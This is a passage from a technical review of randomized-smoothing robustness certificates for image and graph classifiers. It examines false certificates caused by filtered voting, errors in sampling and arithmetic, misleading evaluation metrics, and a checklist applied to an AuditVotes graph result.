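The gap between the first two rows doesn't prove that the extra certificates are false, because the sound calculation might be too cautious. Khilji and colleagues therefore searched for label changes inside the claimed radii. They picked 128 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind, without looking at the model's outputs. The released code claimed a positive radius for 107 of them, and the researchers attacked those 107 with projected gradient descent.

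The search found 12 candidates. For each, the researchers drew 250,000 new noisy copies of the original image and another 250,000 of the shifted one. These samples confirmed all 12 label changes, at distances between 86% and 99% of a lower bound on the claimed radius. The chance of one or more errors among these confirmations is at most 0.1%. At least 12 of the 128 images therefore had false certificates, and the attack could have missed others. The sample is too small and unrepresentative to give a rate for the whole dataset.

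Another image, which the researchers chose because it looked vulnerable, shows how the certificate can fail. Out of a million copies, the filter kept 52,295 votes for "horse" and 965 for "dog". "Horse" had 98% of the votes for these two classes, but those votes came from only 5% of all copies. The claimed radius was at least 0.51. After a shift of 0.46, which is within that radius, "dog" led by 17,611 votes to 7,182.

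Khilji and colleagues also designed a filter for which the retained shares do support a certificate. It keeps a copy only if one weighted sum of its pixels falls in one of two narrow bands, which limits how widely the retained copies spread. At radius 0.2, they certified 892 of 2,000 images with this filter, 725 with the sound calculation above, and 948 without any filter.

### The same step in the graph proof

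Khilji and colleagues examined the image code but not the graph certificate. The graph proof in *AuditVotes* contains the same mistake, because it treats the likelihood ratio between the original and the attacked graph as unaffected by the filter. For a retained copy, the ratio should also be multiplied by the attacked graph's retention rate and divided by the original graph's.

An example shows that this can produce a false certificate. Let p_minus = 0.6 and p_plus = 0.01, and suppose the attacker deletes one edge. As in the earlier example, that edge appears in 40% of the noisy copies of the original graph and 1% of those of the attacked graph. The GNN predicts class A with high confidence whenever the edge is present. Without the edge it predicts class B, but its confidence is high enough to pass the filter in only one copy out of ten, depending on other edges.

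On the original graph, the filter retains a vote for A in 40% of the copies and a vote for B in 6%, so A has 87% of the retained votes. From that share, the recipe for random flips guarantees that A keeps at least 78% after one deletion. But on the attacked graph, the filter retains a vote for A in 1% of the copies and a vote for B in 9.9%, so B wins by about ten to one.

So the theorem is false for arbitrary filters. The SimAug column in the table of graph results still holds because it doesn't depend on the theorem. The filtered results do, except for additions on PubMed, where the filter discards nothing. How far they would fall depends on how many copies the filter discards, which can't be worked out from the certified accuracies. Anyone with the vote counts can redo the calculation by treating "discarded" as an extra class and applying the recipe to shares of all copies.

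### Errors in sampling, tuning and arithmetic

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, if the program departs from the theorem. For example, a program that reuses CERTIFY's first batch to compute the bound can roughly double the chance of a false certificate, because two classes can have shares near one half and either might by chance receive enough votes to be certified.

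The failure probability grows if the program tries many settings on each input and reports the largest radius. With 20 attempts at alpha = 0.001, it can reach 2%. Dividing alpha among all the classes or settings before looking at the votes corrects for this.

Two certificates can share noise samples if their failure probabilities are added, because the sum bounds the chance that either fails, even when the errors are correlated. The dual method of Sun and colleagues could therefore use the same samples to certify both the noise level and the class.

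Filters also cause a problem if the program keeps drawing copies until it has 10,000 retained votes. The total number of copies is then random, but the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes a fixed total, so the defender needs a different bound.

Tuning on the test data leaves each certificate valid but inflates the reported certified accuracy. Suppose ten settings all have a true certified accuracy of 50%, and a researcher measures each on 100 inputs. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score nearly 58% on average. The errors are partly correlated when the settings are tested on the same inputs, which reduces the effect. Khilji and colleagues avoided this problem in their threshold comparison by choosing settings on 1,000 images and measuring on the other 9,000.

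The Gaussian proof assumes real numbers, but a computer rounds the sum of a pixel and its noise to the nearest value it can store. The possible rounded values depend slightly on the original pixel, so a contrived classifier could use the last digits of a noisy copy to learn something about the original. The proof does not account for this. Khilji and colleagues do not address this problem in their certificates and refer to Voráček and Hein's 2023 paper, *Sound randomized smoothing in floating-point arithmetic*, for a remedy. Random edge flips avoid this rounding because every noisy entry is exactly 0 or 1.

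Rounding can also cause an error in the last step of a certificate. Rosenfeld and colleagues' label-flipping certificates sometimes require a rival's vote share to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁵. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 1 − 10⁻¹⁸⁵ rounds to 1. A program therefore has to work with the rival's share directly, because if it stored A's share instead, it could issue an infinite radius.

### Forcing the system to abstain

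An attacker may be able to stop a certified system from answering. Suppose σ = 0.5 and class A has 90% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.64. A shift of 0.6 can lower A's share to 53%. The certificate still holds, because A wins the ideal vote. But with 1,000 noisy copies and alpha = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class only if that class gets about 55% of the votes, so PREDICT would abstain about nine times out of ten.

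Drawing 10,000 copies solves the problem at this distance. A defender limited to 1,000 copies can instead claim a smaller radius. PREDICT returns A at least 99.9% of the time if A's true share is 60% or more, and the share stays in that range for any shift up to about 0.51. The defender should report this smaller radius if abstaining would cause problems, for example by sending a transaction to a human reviewer.

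### Scores that flatter a classifier

A few very easy inputs can inflate the average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Suppose σ = 1 and a defender draws 100,000 noisy copies of each of 100 images. A classifier that certifies every image at a radius of 0.5 scores 0.50. A second classifier scores 0.53 even though it misclassifies 86 images, because it gets a unanimous vote on the other 14 and each receives 3.81, the maximum radius for that many copies. Drawing a million copies of each image would raise the second classifier's score to 0.61 without changing the classifier.

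Horváth and colleagues' ensemble with consistency training also gained proportionally more in average radius than in certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy at a few radii fixed in advance is harder to inflate than average radius and easier to interpret.

Certified accuracy can still hide large differences between classes. Smoothing erases narrow regions and shrinks somewhat wider ones, so a class that tends to occupy small regions accounts for most of the lost accuracy. In one dimension with σ = 0.5, for example, an interval 0.8 wide shrinks to about 0.59.

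Khilji and colleagues' results for their two-band filter differed widely between classes. At radius 0.2, the sound calculation certified 36% of all images, but 53.5% of ships and only 19% of cats. Part of the gap comes from ordinary accuracy, which was 77% for ships and 54.5% for cats. Even among correctly classified images, it certified about 69% of ships and 35% of cats. Separating the effect of smoothing from the difficulty of recognising cats would require the same network's results without noise.

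Publishing individual radii could help attackers. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) made attacks on GNNs more effective by concentrating them on the nodes with the smallest certified sizes.

On graphs, the number of edits a certificate covers can also be misleading. If a certificate on Cora-ML covers 20 deletions, any paper with at most 20 neighbours must keep its label even when the attacker deletes all its citations, and most papers have that few. The GNN can then use only the paper's own words and any edges that a repair step builds from them. Such a certificate is little evidence that the GNN uses citations robustly, because the prediction does not need them.

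For additions, certifying against a large budget may mean guaranteeing the wrong behaviour. If a bank account gains 20 links to known fraudsters, a fraud detector probably should change its answer. A small budget can be equally meaningless if an attacker can easily create hundreds of links. The defender should therefore base the budget on how hard each edit is for the attacker and at what point the correct label would change.

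### A checklist applied to one graph result

In its most striking result, *AuditVotes* reports that SimAug and the filter together certify 71.3% of Cora-ML test papers against 20 added edges, a 409.3% improvement over the ordinary vote.

1. **What may the attacker change?** Up to 20 new edges anywhere in the graph, after training. Deleted edges, altered features and poisoned training data are outside this certificate. The test papers were not in the training graph, so the GNN could not have memorised their surroundings.

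2. **Does the proof bound shares of all noisy copies?** With the filter it does not. Without the filter it does, and the certified accuracy is 71.2%. The faulty theorem therefore hardly matters for this particular result.

3. **Can the samples support the claim?** The noise settings are p_plus = 0.2 and p_minus = 0.6. Under the recipe, 20 additions require a vote share of about 97.8% if a single rival has all the other votes. A unanimous vote of 10,000 copies proves about 99.9%, so the claim is feasible.

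4. **Did the same votes choose the class and bound its share?** They did, but the procedure divides alpha by the number of classes, which allows for the choice. The guarantee holds for each paper separately. With alpha = 0.001 and about 560 test papers, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.56.

5. **Which data determined the settings?** The researchers searched two values of p_plus and four of p_minus for additions. They set aside validation nodes, but their description of the search does not specify whether those nodes decided the choice. A reader should check this in the code.

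6. **Is the budget meaningful?** The attacker could attach all 20 edges to one paper, several times as many as it normally has. A paper's topic does not depend on who cites it, so the label should indeed stay the same. The same budget would need a new justification on a financial network.

7. **Is the baseline any good?** The ordinary vote has a certified accuracy of 14.0%. Cora-ML has seven classes, so always predicting the most common one would be right at least 14.3% of the time, whatever the attacker did. An improvement of 409.3% over a classifier that has learned nothing is not informative.

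8. **Would a classifier that ignores the edges do as well?** The repair step joins the most similar pairs of papers in every noisy copy, whether or not a citation exists. By its own formula, this fixes roughly 4,800 edges on Cora-ML that no edge attack can touch. A defender could build a similar graph from the papers' words alone, run a GCN on it and get an unlimited radius against edge changes, with no sampling. The main results table compares SimAug only with the ordinary vote and two other repair methods. Unless 71.2% exceeds the ordinary accuracy of such a words-only classifier, the certificate gives the defender nothing that ignoring the citations would not.
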